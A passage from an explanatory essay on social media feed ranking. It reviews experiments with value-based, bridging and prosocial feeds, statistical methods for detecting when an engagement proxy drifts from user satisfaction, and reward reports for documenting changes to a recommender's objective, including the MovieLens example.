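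Even a perfect prediction of survey answers would cover only what the viewer thinks soon after watching. Someone who laughs at a video humiliating a stranger may truthfully say they are satisfied, and the survey would not measure the harm to the stranger.

### Ranking by users' own values

A platform could instead ask people what they want their feed to promote in general. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, a language model labelled posts for 19 basic values, as in the study by Epstein and colleagues. The system then scored each post by combining its labels with a person's weights, which set how much to amplify or dampen each value. In the first experiment, the weights for 141 people came from a questionnaire. In the second, 250 people set their own weights with on-screen controls and watched their feed change.

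Participants then saw their own Twitter feed in two unlabelled orders, one based on their values and one chosen by Twitter, and had to work out which was which. They could tell the two apart, but less easily when they had adjusted many values at once. Across 188 feeds, the two orders agreed on only about 53% of pairs of posts, compared with 50% expected by chance.

This shows that people can recognize a feed built on their values, but not that they would still be glad of it after a month. Nobody used the feed over time, so its effect on use is unknown. The same is true of the feed that Milli and colleagues built from stated preferences. People might also choose admirable values and then find the resulting feed dull.

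A collaboration between Meta and academics could answer some of these questions, because it changes the feed that people use every day. WIRED's *Platforms Can Optimize for Metrics Beyond Engagement* explains that Facebook users who opt in get a ranking that responds to their feedback over several months. Researchers from Toronto, Berkeley, MIT and other universities work on it with Meta's staff and nonprofit groups. The team doesn't seem to have published any results yet, on either satisfaction or use. When it does, the results will probably come from volunteers who care more about their feeds than most users and are more willing to keep giving feedback.

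### Feeds that reward agreement across groups

Other alternatives try to improve how a feed affects society. One, called bridging, favours posts that appeal to people who usually disagree. An attack on one party mostly pleases the other, so requiring approval from both sides should filter out much of this content. Suppose one post gets 100 likes from Democrats and none from Republicans, while another gets 30 from each. Counting all likes ranks the first post higher, but counting only the likes from the less enthusiastic side ranks the second higher, by 30 to 0. Cunningham and colleagues cite an internal Facebook study from 2020, which found that comments with engagement from a politically diverse audience tended to be of much higher quality. The University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs* describes an experiment in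 which a bridging ranking increased agreement between liberals and conservatives in some cases.

Researchers at Northwestern University and the University of Chicago instead reduced the influence of extreme users. They recruited 2,000 American users of Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build feeds, for the eight weeks around the 2024 election and randomly assigned each to one of three feeds, according to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment*. One feed ranked posts by predicted engagement, one was chronological, and the third demoted people who post constantly and made toxic posts less likely to appear and constructive ones more likely.

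Compared with the chronological feed, the engagement feed increased moral outrage and political content by roughly 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it. The third feed contained less toxicity and outrage than the engagement feed, and after the election its users enjoyed Bluesky more. The engagement feed did not significantly change how much people posted, liked or shared.

That last result is good news for anyone who wants to replace engagement ranking, but it also raises a doubt about the comparison. Facebook's and Instagram's rankings did hold people for longer than a chronological feed. If the researchers' engagement feed was less effective than those rankings, it was easier to beat on enjoyment. The third feed also combined three changes, so we can't tell from the experiment which of them helped. And Bluesky's users lean left, so it's unclear how well the results would apply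 to a more politically mixed audience.

### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

The largest independent test so far, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), randomly assigned 9,386 people to their usual ranking or to one of five alternatives, three of which had won a competition among researchers. A browser extension changed what participants saw on Facebook, Reddit and X on their computers for up to six months around the 2024 American election. The table gives each alternative's effect on an index of hostility between parties, in standard deviations.

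| Alternative | What it did | Effect on hostility |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank bridging | Moved up posts showing qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | Not significant |
| Uprank bridging, downrank toxic | Also moved down insults and moral outrage | -0.042 |
| Challenging stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that defy party stereotypes | Not significant |
| Diverse approval | Replaced political posts with ones likely to interest both parties | Not significant |
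| Add news | Inserted stories from 95 credible and politically varied sources | -0.044 |

Averaged over all five, hostility fell by 0.027 standard deviations. On a 100-point scale, the gap between people's feelings about their own party and the other one narrowed by 1.5 points, partly because they felt less warmly towards their own. The evidence isn't overwhelming, because the team tested ten main outcomes, and with that many, one can easily pass the usual 5% threshold by luck. But all five estimates point the same way, and the effect is similar in size to the one Piccardi and colleagues found on X. The algorithms had no detectable effect on well-being, knowledge of the news or support for political violence.

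People spent 22 seconds less a day on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X. The title of the team's summary, *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, fits X better than Facebook or Reddit. Stray and colleagues infer that not every platform has found the best trade-off between its business and society's interests, so X may have been able to improve on both. That is plausible, but the extension couldn't alter or measure feeds on phones, where people do most of their scrolling, so some of the change may come from people switching devices.

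The test's length is a strength, because participants had months to get used to their new feeds. Like the earlier field experiments, though, the test couldn't capture any change in what people post. If a whole platform adopted one of these rankings, politicians and publishers might make their posts less hostile, or they might learn to write hostile posts that a language model mistakes for compassionate ones.

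Participants also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 standard deviations on average. The decline came mainly from challenging stereotypes (-0.064) and adding news (-0.068). Adding news may have worsened the experience because the news was upsetting or pushed out posts from accounts people had chosen to follow. It also reduced hostility between parties the most, but a platform that ranked by user satisfaction would probably drop it. Moving bridging posts up and toxic ones down mostly avoided this conflict, reducing hostility by almost as much without a significant decline in how people rated their experience.

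## How can a platform detect that a proxy is drifting from its goal?

Proxy drift is a change over time in the relation between a proxy and its goal. It can happen while the system predicts the proxy as well as ever. Suppose the team behind the invented feed chose its reply weight of 10 in January, after a survey showed that users valued the posts that drew replies. By June, users may no longer value such posts, even if the code hasn't changed. New users have joined, an election campaign has started, and authors have learned which posts get replies.

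### Three kinds of drift

Engineers who maintain prediction models usually monitor changes in the inputs and in prediction accuracy, but detecting proxy drift requires a different check.

| What changes | Example | What reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Political posts rise from 5% to 20% of the pool during an election | Counts of posts by topic, language and age |
| Predictions | A bigger reply button makes people reply more often than the model expects | Predicted replies compared with actual replies |
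| Relation between proxy and goal | People reply as often as before, but more of the replies are arguments they regret | Some measure of the goal |

Retraining the model on recent data often fixes the first two. It doesn't fix proxy drift, and may make the feed worse, because a retrained model gets better at finding the posts that start arguments. Accuracy dashboards miss the problem because they contain only the first two rows of a table like this one:

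| | January | June |
|---|---|---|
| Average predicted chance of a reply | 4% | 4% |
| Viewers who replied | 4% | 4% |
| Repliers who said the post was worth their time | 70% | 45% |

In *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, Li, Nath and colleagues (2026) describe the same problem at Meta, where they predict how changes to a chat assistant will affect its use. The first item on their checklist is whether the behaviour the model learns to predict represents the outcome the company cares about. If it doesn't, the model can give precise scores for the wrong thing, and later calibration won't fix them. They tested their system as a whole but did not test this item separately.

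### A standing random survey

The most direct check is a monthly survey that asks a random sample of users about posts they have just seen, using the same wording each time. The answers work best as an oversight metric, which the platform monitors but leaves out of the reward, because they stop being an independent check once the ranking system learns from them.

The number of answers needed depends mostly on how small a fall the team wants to catch. To compare two periods with satisfied shares of p₁ and p₂:

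answers per period = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% of comparisons in which nothing has changed. The 0.84 sets the survey's power, its chance of detecting a fall of that size, at 80%.

| Fall in satisfied answers | Answers needed per period (about) |
|---|---|
| 60% to 50% | 385 |
| 60% to 55% | 1,530 |
| 60% to 57% | 4,200 |
| 60% to 59% | 37,800 |

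If 2% of people answer, as in Google's study of response rates, a platform must send 210,000 surveys to get 4,200 answers. A large platform can do that easily, but it needs 4,200 answers from each segment the team wants to follow separately.

The comparison assumes that the same kinds of people answer in both periods. If contented users get tired of the question and stop answering, the satisfied share falls although nobody is less satisfied. Slow declines are also hard to detect. If the satisfied share falls by half a percentage point a month, it will be down three points after six months, but a survey of 4,200 people has only about an 8% chance of detecting the drop from one month to the next. The team should therefore compare each month with a fixed baseline.

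A proxy can drift even while average satisfaction stays steady. Suppose that in January users said they were satisfied in 70% of answers about the half of posts with the highest predicted replies, and in 50% of answers about the other half. In June the figures are 62% and 58%. The average is 60% both times, but predicted replies are now a much weaker indicator of which posts people value. To detect this, the team has to store the prediction with each answer and track the gap between the halves. Detecting a change in that gap takes about four times as many answers as detecting an equally large change in the average.

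### Posts the ranking doesn't show

The survey is also limited because people can only answer questions about posts they saw. For example, a ranking might choose from 400 posts and show any that score high on either engagement or quality.

| Posts | In the pool | Shown |
|---|---|---|
| High engagement, high quality | 100 | 100 |
| High engagement, low quality | 100 | 100 |
| Low engagement, high quality | 100 | 100 |
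| Low engagement, low quality | 100 | 0 |

In the pool, half the posts are high quality, whatever their engagement. Among the posts shown, half the high-engagement posts and all the low-engagement ones are high quality, so engagement looks like a sign of poor quality. The ranking created this relation by hiding the posts that were low in both engagement and quality. If the platform changes how much quality counts in the ranking, the relation will change too, and a monitor built on these data could report drift even if users and posts haven't changed. Cunningham and colleagues warn that, for this reason, the underlying correlation can't be learned from the correlation among displayed posts, or from comparing the average quality of a ranked feed with that of a chronological one.

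A platform can correct for how often it shows each post by filling a few slots at random and recording the probability of each choice. If the system shows post A in 90% of these slots and post B in 10%, weighting each result by the inverse of its probability makes both posts count as if they had appeared equally often. Surveys use the same method to correct for response rates. It only works for posts that had some chance of appearing, so a platform that randomizes only among the 500 candidates in the final ranking learns nothing about the millions that an earlier model discarded.

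Random slots show users some worse posts. With 10 million users who each see 50 posts a day, 210,000 random slots a month make up about 0.001% of the feed. With 10,000 users, they make up 1.4%, which people might notice.

Netflix has built a monitoring system on this kind of data. In *Beyond Raw Engagement*, Guo, Tong and colleagues (2026) estimate how much engagement the service would lose if the recommender replaced an item with its next-best choice. Suppose one row of films gets 8 plays per 100 visits, and its replacement would get 7. A second row gets 5, and its replacement would get 2. The second row adds 3 plays per 100 visits and the first adds only 1, even though the first gets more plays in total.

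Guo and colleagues checked their estimates against 11 experiments that actually removed rows from the homepage. The estimates accounted for 82% of the variation in the measured losses, which is good agreement, though from few experiments. In regular use, the system showed a sudden dip for one title while similar titles stayed fairly stable, which led engineers to a fault in how the training data assigned positive labels to that title. A play count could have dipped too, but it would have been harder to tell whether the model was faulty or people had stopped liking the title.

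That fault was in the data, though, and the 11 experiments measured engagement. The method helps a platform find out why engagement changed, but it doesn't show whether members valued what they watched. Netflix could study that by replacing plays with survey answers in the same calculation.

### What a holdout adds

When satisfied answers fall from 60% to 57%, the cause may be the ranking or a depressing month of news. A holdout helps to separate the two, because the users kept on an older system live through the same news. The team compares the current ranking with the old one on both the proxy and the goal:

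| Current ranking minus old ranking | March | December |
|---|---|---|
| Replies | +5% | +9% |
| Satisfied answers | +1 point | -2 points |

In this invented case, the changes made since January raised replies throughout the year, but by December they were also making users less satisfied. As above, each group needs about 4,200 survey answers to detect a three-point difference. Questions about particular posts are more useful than questions about life in general. Cunningham and colleagues report that ranking changes seldom shift well-being or overall satisfaction enough for a typical experiment to measure.

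In practice, the comparison is harder to interpret. *Evaluating for the long term* points out that a company usually keeps adding features for the users outside the holdout, so the difference between the groups reflects many changes and can't easily be traced to one of them. If the old system's model keeps learning from everyone's data, it absorbs some of the new ranking's effects. If engineers cut it off from those data, it may behave unlike any system the company would run. Holdouts also take engineering work and deprive some users of improvements. They miss any effect on what people write, as with Facebook's 2018 reward.

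Participants in the workshop behind *Evaluating for the long term*, 26 people with experience at 15 platforms and four universities, mostly thought that longer tests rarely reverse the direction of an effect found in a short test. Microsoft had looked for an experiment in which a significant effect in one direction became significant in the other, and found none. The exceptions are mostly in pricing, in games that push players too hard to spend, and in changes to the quality or relevance of content. In one such case, Bing deliberately made its search results worse. Users worked harder to refine their queries, which would appear as engagement on many dashboards, but they gradually lost confidence and came back less often.

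A platform that can run only a few long holdouts should therefore use them to test changes to quality and relevance. The estimate that reversals are rare is somewhat uncertain, because teams tend to stop experiments with very large effects early, and few companies have systematically published their long-run results.

### Comparing many past experiments

A large platform runs thousands of short experiments a year, and each one is a small test of the proxy. The team can plot every past change as a point, with its effect on the proxy on one axis and its effect on the goal on the other. If the proxy is good, most changes that raised it will also have raised the goal.

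The trouble is that each measured effect is a true effect plus sampling noise, and both effects come from the same users. If chance puts slightly more enthusiastic people in the treatment group, replies and retention both look better, although the change did nothing. When noise and true effects vary equally on both axes,

observed correlation = (true correlation + r × noise ratio) ÷ (1 + noise ratio)

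Here r is the correlation of the errors, and the noise ratio is the variance of the noise divided by the variance of the true effects. With an r of 0.8:

| True correlation | Noise ratio | Observed correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.40 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| -0.5 | 1 | 0.15 |
| -0.5 | 0.1 | -0.38 |

In the third row, the plot slopes upward even though the proxy and the goal tend to move in opposite directions. Running larger experiments reduces this distortion because noise shrinks as the number of users grows, but running more experiments of the same size doesn't help because the distortion affects each of them.

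Bibaut and colleagues at Netflix developed several corrections. The simplest estimates the noise from differences between individual users and subtracts it. In the first row of the table, the observed variances are 2 and the observed covariance is 0.8. Subtracting noise variances of 1 and a noise covariance of 0.8 leaves the correct covariance of zero. This method assumes that the noise has the same structure in every experiment. The jackknife, which leaves out one user at a time, doesn't need that assumption but requires heavy computation on user-level data. A third method is more precise but can give badly wrong estimates if a change also affects the goal other than through the proxy. On Netflix's own data, subtracting the noise reduced the bias by about 63%.

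At Google, Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, worked with 307 experiments on a recommender and found error correlations of around 0.6 for many proxies. Their statistical model treats the true effects as draws from one bell-shaped distribution and estimates its shape after allowing for the noise in each experiment. They judge a proxy by how well its measured effect tracks the true effect on the goal:

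proxy quality = true correlation ÷ √(1 + noise ratio of the proxy)

The best proxy therefore depends on the size of the experiment. Suppose return visits have a true correlation of 0.8 with the goal but a noise ratio of 4 in a small test, and clicks have a correlation of 0.5 and a noise ratio of 0.25. Clicks are then the better proxy, scoring 0.45 against 0.36 for return visits. In a test with 100 times as many users, return visits are better, scoring 0.78 against 0.50 for clicks. A team that moves to larger experiments may need a new proxy even if the old one has not drifted.

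Tripuraneni and colleagues acknowledge that their model may not cope well when conditions change a lot over time. This seriously limits its use for detecting drift, because pooling several years of experiments averages the old relation between proxy and goal with the new one. A platform could analyse each year separately, but each analysis would then have fewer experiments. With 100 experiments a year, a fall in the correlation from 0.6 to 0.4 would be statistically significant slightly less than half the time, even if there were no noise in the effects.

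### Is correcting for noise always worth it?

In *The Noise Is the Signal*, Provenzano (2026) argues that removing the shared noise can make it harder to choose between proxies. He studied 262 experiments and 69 candidate proxies at the online retailer Zalando, with short-term profit as the outcome. Even with a median of 2.25 million customers in each group, only about 10% of the variation in measured profit effects came from real differences between experiments, and the rest was noise.

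To avoid shared noise, Provenzano randomly split the customers in each experiment into two halves, then compared the effect on the proxy in one half with the effect on profit in the other. The proxies that did well by this measure also tended to have the highest error correlations, which makes sense if metrics that are correlated across customers also tend to respond together to product changes. In simulations based on the archive, the uncorrected correlation ranked two proxies correctly 82% of the time, compared with 64% for the most aggressive correction and 85% for a mild one that adjusted only for the proxy's own noise. The methods ranked in much the same order on real experiments, but none of the differences was significant on its own.

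Shared noise is more dangerous when a platform is watching one proxy for drift than when it is choosing among 69. If the errors are correlated at 0.8 and the noise ratio is 1, a proxy whose true correlation falls from 0.8 to zero still shows an observed correlation of 0.4. The noise hides half the fall, and many teams would find 0.4 acceptable. Splitting the users into halves avoids this, but each estimate then uses half as many people.

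Another approach is to check the decisions a proxy leads to instead of its correlation with the goal. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) uses 123 past Netflix experiments to estimate how much a goal metric would have gained under different launch rules. Netflix adopted a new proxy based on the results. Li and colleagues went further by fixing their formula before the experiments they tested it on. On older experiments, some of which had helped to build the formula, a simpler engagement score did almost as well as the full formula (75.8% against 82.9% on a measure that combines missed effects with false ones). On 113 later comparisons, the simpler score fell to 34.3% and got the direction of the effect wrong 31 times, while the full formula scored 81.1% with no direction errors.

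A team that tested the simpler score only on the old experiments would have trusted it. The later experiments may have tested different kinds of change, so the collapse isn't clear evidence of drift. The routine would still suit a feed well, because the team could count each quarter how often last year's proxy predicted the wrong direction of change. Meta's outcome was itself engagement, so a feed team would need to score the proxy against survey answers or retention instead.

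### The surrogate index

Detecting drift is slow if a platform has to wait for long-run outcomes. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining several short-term outcomes into a prediction of the long-term one. For example, an analyst first uses past data to learn how active days and new follows in the first two weeks predict retention after six months. Suppose each extra active day predicts 2 percentage points more retention and each new follow predicts 1 point more. If a new ranking adds 0.5 active days and 0.1 follows per user, the index predicts a gain of 1.1 points, months before the platform can measure it.

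*Many Hands Make Light Work* (Hartog, Lei and colleagues, 2026) sets out the two assumptions behind the index. Surrogacy means that two users with the same first two weeks have the same prospects, whichever ranking they had. It fails easily for a permanent change, because the new ranking keeps affecting users after those two weeks. Comparability means that the relation between early behavior and later outcomes in past data still holds in the new experiment. Proxy drift is a failure of comparability, and the index can't detect it because an index built in January keeps converting active days into retention at January's rate.

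Hartog and colleagues studied 196 experiments at DoorDash, a delivery company, and found signs that both assumptions fail. Their alternative method finds past experiments whose effects developed similarly over the first 20 days and uses their later results to predict the new experiment's effect on day 55. This relaxes both assumptions but needs a large archive of long experiments.

The index has nevertheless done fairly well at Netflix. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) compared predictions from 14 days of data with results after 63 days in 200 experiments. The two led to the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time, but a rule that always predicted "no clear effect" would have agreed about 79% of the time, because that share of the 63-day results was not significant. Of the changes the index would have launched, 79% had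 significant gains at 63 days and none were significantly harmful. It identified 65% of all the changes that had significant gains at 63 days. The test was easy, though, because the index used early values of the same metric, and the 63-day average included the first 14 days.

Bernard, Lee and Wang's *Estimating long term treatment effects without long term outcome data* checked the method against long-term randomized trials outside technology companies. The estimates were more precise than direct measurement but too low on average. This is awkward for monitoring, because people are less likely to check an estimate further when its margin of error is narrow.

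According to *Evaluating for the long term*, a platform can't validate any such index without at least some long-run experiments. One participant described how a team can break an index by acting on it. For example, people who are active on day 7 may tend to be active on day 60. If the team then sends everyone a notification every seven days, activity on day 7 goes up but becomes much less useful for predicting activity on day 60.

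### Looking for groups where the proxy points the wrong way

Amudala's simulations suggested that a proxy can track the long-term outcome on average but fail for some users. PROXIMA, the method behind those simulations, calls a group of users "fragile" in an experiment if the proxy moved one way in that group while the long-term outcome moved the other way across all users. It scores a proxy from 0 to 1 using a weighted average of three measures: the correlation between effects on the proxy and on the outcome across experiments, rescaled to 0–1 (60%); the share of experiments in which the two move in the same direction (20%); and the share of groups that are not fragile (20%).

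| Data | Simulated experiments | Same direction overall | Fragile groups | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criteo (advertising, 14 million records) | 50 | 100% | 13% | 0.80 |
| KuaiRec (short videos, about 7,000 users) | 30 | 97% | 68% | 0.62 |

The agreement on direction is weak evidence. The 50 advertising experiments are random pieces of a single trial, so they test the same treatment 50 times. In the video data, the long-term outcome improved in 29 of the 30 experiments, so launching every change without looking at any metric would also have been right 97% of the time.

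The fragile groups are more interesting, but they need careful reading. If a group's true effect is one standard error in size, its estimate will have the wrong sign 16% of the time by chance, and PROXIMA doesn't correct for the number of groups it checks. It also compares each group's proxy with the overall outcome instead of the group's own. In the earlier streaming example, loyal subscribers watched more, wavering ones watched less and left, and overall retention fell. PROXIMA would flag the loyal half, whose retention hadn't changed, but not the half that was leaving. A platform that has the data should compare the proxy and the outcome within each group.

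### A monitoring plan for the invented feed

The team behind the invented feed could start with four checks:

| What to watch | For whom | What triggers action |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted against actual replies | Everyone | An error of more than 10%: retrain the model |
| Satisfied answers, against January | Everyone and four segments | A fall of more than 2.1 points, two months running: review the reply weight |
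| Gap in satisfied answers between posts with high and low predicted replies, in random slots | Politics and other topics separately | The gap halves: review the reply weight |
| Current ranking against a holdout with a reply weight of 3 | Everyone | Replies significantly up and satisfied answers significantly down: review the reply weight |

The four segments should be those where replies are most likely to mean different things, such as posts by friends, posts by strangers, political posts, and posts shown to people who joined in the past three months. The platform should choose them in advance, because an analyst who looks through a hundred groups after a bad month will find some that seem to be in trouble.

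The threshold is 2.1 points, though the team wants to catch a fall of 3, because a threshold of 3 would miss a true 3-point fall half the time. With 4,200 answers per period, a measured fall of 2.1 points is already statistically significant, and when the true fall is 3 points, the measured fall will exceed 2.1 about 80% of the time.

A team that tracks five monthly series makes 60 comparisons a year. If nothing has changed, each comparison has a 2.5% chance of showing a significant fall, so the team should expect 1.5 false alarms a year. Requiring a second significant fall the next month cuts this to about one every three or four years. But the team then waits a month longer, and the chance that a real fall of 3 points triggers a review at the first opportunity drops from 80% to about 69%.

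Whether that exchange is worthwhile depends on the consequences of a false alarm. If two engineers spend a fortnight on data each time, the single-month rule takes about six weeks of work a year, which is a small loss compared with months of a worse feed. If the team immediately cuts the reply weight to 3, post A overtakes post B, and people who enjoyed the conversations under posts like B lose them for no reason. Frequent false alarms also teach people to ignore real ones. A sensible compromise is to let one bad month start an investigation and require two before anyone changes the weight. The team should write these rules down before the first results arrive, ideally in the feed's reward report.

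The platform can start with the explanations that are easiest to check, such as a change in the survey's wording or response rate, or a redesign that caused accidental replies. If it rules those out, it can use the random slots to check whether replies still correlate with satisfied survey answers, and the holdout to check whether people with a lower reply weight are equally unhappy. If they are, the cause may be the news, or authors everywhere may have begun writing to get replies.

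### What monitoring can't reach

All these checks depend on some measure of the goal, and that measure can drift too. Suppose 600 of a feed's 1,000 users are satisfied, and then 100 of the dissatisfied ones leave. The satisfied share rises from 60% to 67%, although nobody's experience has improved. Retention data would show that users left, but the platform would need an exit survey to learn why. Users who have come to like what the feed gives them will also say they are satisfied, even if they would have disliked it earlier.

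A baseline has a similar weakness. If the proxy was already a poor guide in January, comparisons with January will show no drift.

Failures are hardest to detect when they concern goals that nobody has decided to measure. In the invented feed's survey, the team asks viewers whether a post was worth their time, but doesn't ask the politician whom the post mocks or the viewer's daughter, who would have liked help with her homework. If the feed gets worse for them, every metric on the team's dashboard can stay the same.

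## What is a reward report, and how does it record changes to a reward?

A reward report is a living document in which designers record what a system optimizes, why they chose that, what they are watching and what they have changed. Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2022) propose it in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*. Suppose satisfaction with the invented feed falls in May, and the team wants to know why the reply weight is 10. The engineer who chose it has left. The code's history contains the number and the date, but not the survey result behind the choice or what would justify changing it. A reward report is meant to preserve this missing information.

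### What model cards leave out

Reward reports build on model cards, which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019. A model card is a short document that accompanies a trained model and describes how well the model performs, including for different groups of people. *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (Mehta, Rogers and Gilbert, 2023) describes the best-known example, the card for a program that detects smiles in photographs. It gives the rates of different errors so readers can check for bias by age, gender or race.

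Gilbert and colleagues argue that writing a new model card for the feed's reply predictor every few months wouldn't be enough, because a deployed system changes its surroundings and each update can undo earlier efforts to limit harm. Model cards also don't cover why the designers chose a method, what they expected from it or what evidence would prove them wrong. And people outside a company often use a model through an interface that stays the same while the model behind it changes.

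The invented feed's January and June model cards would be almost identical, because the model predicted replies equally well in both months. A standard card has no place for the survey answers that revealed the drift, or for the reply weight, which isn't part of any prediction model. A team could add both to a model card, so reward reports and model cards differ mostly in what their templates prompt people to write down.

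### Three kinds of feedback

Gilbert and colleagues distinguish three ways a system and the world respond to each other. *Designing societally beneficial reinforcement learning systems* (Lambert, Snoswell and colleagues, 2022) illustrates them with a thermostat, and the last column applies them to a feed.

| Feedback | What changes | Thermostat | Feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | The system's actions, under a fixed rule | It gets cold, so the furnace comes on | A user likes three recipes, so the next request brings more recipes |
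| Behaviour | The rule itself | The thermostat learns to heat more strongly in winter | The company retrains its models on last week's replies |
| Exogenous | The world outside the system's specification | People in a warmer house dress differently | Authors write posts that provoke replies |

Lambert and colleagues give another example of exogenous feedback, in which a news recommender optimizes for clicks and so leads editors to write clickbait headlines. The recommender treats the supply of articles as fixed, so its reward doesn't reflect the change. Publishers and political parties on Facebook described the same kind of feedback after 2018. Because designers can't reliably predict exogenous feedback, Lambert and colleagues propose documenting how the system and its surroundings change over time.

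The boundary between these kinds of feedback depends partly on how far ahead the system plans. A feed that ranks only for the next click does not account for a user's growing taste for home renovation posts, but a feed that plans over months could.

The reward report framework doesn't require a feed to run on reinforcement learning from end to end, and most feeds don't. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022) describes the way companies deploy ordinary machine learning as "human-driven RL". A feed's launch tests fit that description.

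### The parts of a reward report

The template has 26 fields in six parts.

| Part | What the designers record |
|---|---|
| System details | Who runs the system, since when, and whom to contact |
| Optimization intent | The goal, performance metrics, oversight metrics and known failure modes |
| Institutional interface | Who has a stake in the system, and how they can contest its decisions |
| Implementation | The reward formula, measurements, algorithm, data and limitations |
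| Evaluation | Tests before and after release, and the standards the system must meet |
| System maintenance | The reporting cadence, update triggers and changelog |

Performance metrics include everything in the reward, plus anything the designers use to tune the system. The second part is important for feeds because, without it, a company could truthfully leave retention off the list while choosing every weight to increase retention.

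For each oversight metric, the designers explain why it is outside the reward and why they need to watch it. If the feed's team has written that its survey is an independent check, anyone who later wants to optimize for the survey answers has to address that reason. Under known failure modes, the designers list earlier cases of reward hacking in the same domain and explain how their system avoids them. A team building a new feed would have many cases to list, including the pages that asked Facebook users for one-word comments.

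Measurement details cover how the team measures each quantity, whether the method has changed, and what biases it may have. They should include changes such as a bigger reply button or a reworded survey question, because either can change a metric even if nobody's opinion has changed.

The reporting cadence is how often the designers revisit the report. Update triggers are events that require them to revisit it sooner, such as a metric crossing a threshold or a request from a group with the power to demand an audit. The designers record each update in the changelog, with its date and the reason for it in light of earlier versions. Gilbert and colleagues consider the changelog the main difference between reward reports and other machine learning documentation. They also want designers to write down what they expect a change to do, so that they can later compare that with the result.

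### MovieLens, 1997 to 2015

The paper's appendix contains a reward report for MovieLens, a film recommendation site run by the GroupLens research group at the University of Minnesota. Its main goal is to recommend films that fit each user's taste, and it also supports academic research. Users rate films, and the site predicts how they would rate others. The 2015 version ranks films by this formula:

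score = 0.9 × rank of predicted rating + 0.1 × rank of popularity

Popularity is the number of ratings a film received in the past ten days. The predicted-rating and popularity ranks both run from 0 for the lowest film to 1 for the highest. Suppose film A has a rating rank of 0.95 and a popularity rank of 0.2, and film B has 0.9 on both. A would come first by predicted rating alone, but the formula puts B first, with a score of 0.9 to A's 0.875. The stated reason for including popularity is evidence that blending it with predicted rating improves user satisfaction.

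MovieLens's oversight metrics are the numbers of users, films, ratings and monthly active users, and the number of logins per user. Commercial platforms often treat the number of active users as their main goal, but MovieLens only monitors it.

All 13 entries in the changelog describe real updates, but Gilbert and colleagues compiled the report afterwards from a published history of the site.

| Version | Date | Change |
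|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | August 1997 | First release |
| 0.1 | April 1998 | GroupLens publishes the 100K dataset |
| 1.0 | September 1999 | New interface |
| 1.1 | November 1999 | Media attention brings more users; the site switches to Net Perceptions' recommender |
| 2.0 | February 2000 | New interface, with more information and reviews on film pages |
| 3.0 | February 2003 | New interface and recommender; half-star ratings; users must rate 15 films before getting recommendations; 1M dataset |
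| 3.1 | June 2005 | Discussion forums |
| 3.2 | September 2008 | Users can add films |
| 3.3 | January 2009 | 10M dataset |
| 3.4 | Spring 2009 | Posters and synopses from Netflix |
| 3.5 | January 2012 | New recommender software, same general method |
| 4.0 | November 2014 | New interface; users choose their recommender and rate films by clicking on the predicted rating; the legend explaining the stars disappears; new users pick groups of films instead of rating 15; film information from The Movie Database |
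| 4.1 | March 2015 | 20M dataset; GroupLens also begins to publish regularly updated datasets |

The only change to the reward in the whole history is the addition of popularity in version 4.0. The changelog entry for that version doesn't mention it, although the changelog does include the posters. The report describes the change under performance metrics instead, in a sentence explaining that before version 4.0 the ranking depended only on predicted ratings.

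Other parts of the report are more useful. The section on measurement details says that ratings came in whole stars until 2003, so average ratings from before and after that date aren't strictly comparable. The report also says that showing people a predicted rating may influence the rating they give. It explains that the site dropped the 15-film requirement because new users took 6.8 minutes on average to meet it, and 12.6% never finished.

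The report's section on known failure modes states only that nobody has observed reward hacking or misalignment, and that users can still search for films when predictions are wrong. The lack of observed problems is weak evidence, because the site records when people enter ratings, not when they watched the film, so the effects of its own recommendations are hard to detect. The formula suggests at least one effect to check for. A film near the top of the page is more likely to get ratings, which raise its popularity and help keep it there. The effect may be small, since popularity has a weight of 0.1, but readers couldn't spot the possibility if the report left out the formula.

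### An imaginary motorway and a real chatbot

A second, hypothetical example works better as a changelog. California's transport department uses a reinforcement learning program to guide self-driving cars near a motorway exit. The reward favours steady speeds and safe distances between cars. In April 2021, officials notice that the program behaves oddly around diesel vehicles. They add diesel traffic to the oversight metrics but leave the reward unchanged, because accidents and driver complaints have not increased. In May, they note that far fewer diesel vehicles are using the exit. In June, residents of a nearby town complain about lorries on their streets, and the officials use the changelog to trace the problem to the program.

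The story shows how a record can speed up a diagnosis. It also shows, though Gilbert and colleagues probably didn't intend this, that officials could see the right metric in May but did nothing until people complained.

With help from Meta's team, they also wrote a report on BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released in August 2022. The report is candid about the limits of user feedback. Users reacted positively to only 4% of the largest model's messages and rarely flagged bad ones, so the bot may have been much worse than their feedback suggested. But the field for measurement details is blank, and Meta had not said publicly how often it would retrain the model. As of January 2023, there had been no updates to record in the changelog.

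### A reward report for the invented feed

The following example report uses invented dates and figures. It covers two versions and includes only the fields that matter most for the proxy. The threshold comes from the monitoring plan in the previous section.

| Field | Version 1.0, January 12, 2026 | Version 1.1, July 6, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Show users posts they would choose on reflection | Unchanged |
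| Reward | 1 × P(like) + 10 × P(reply) | 1 × P(like) + 3 × P(reply) |
| Evidence for the reply weight | In random slots, users are satisfied with 70% of posts with high predicted replies and 50% of the rest | The figures are now 61% and 53% |
| Oversight metric | Monthly survey of 4,200 users, outside the reward so that it stays independent; 60% satisfied | 57.4% satisfied in May, 57.0% in June |
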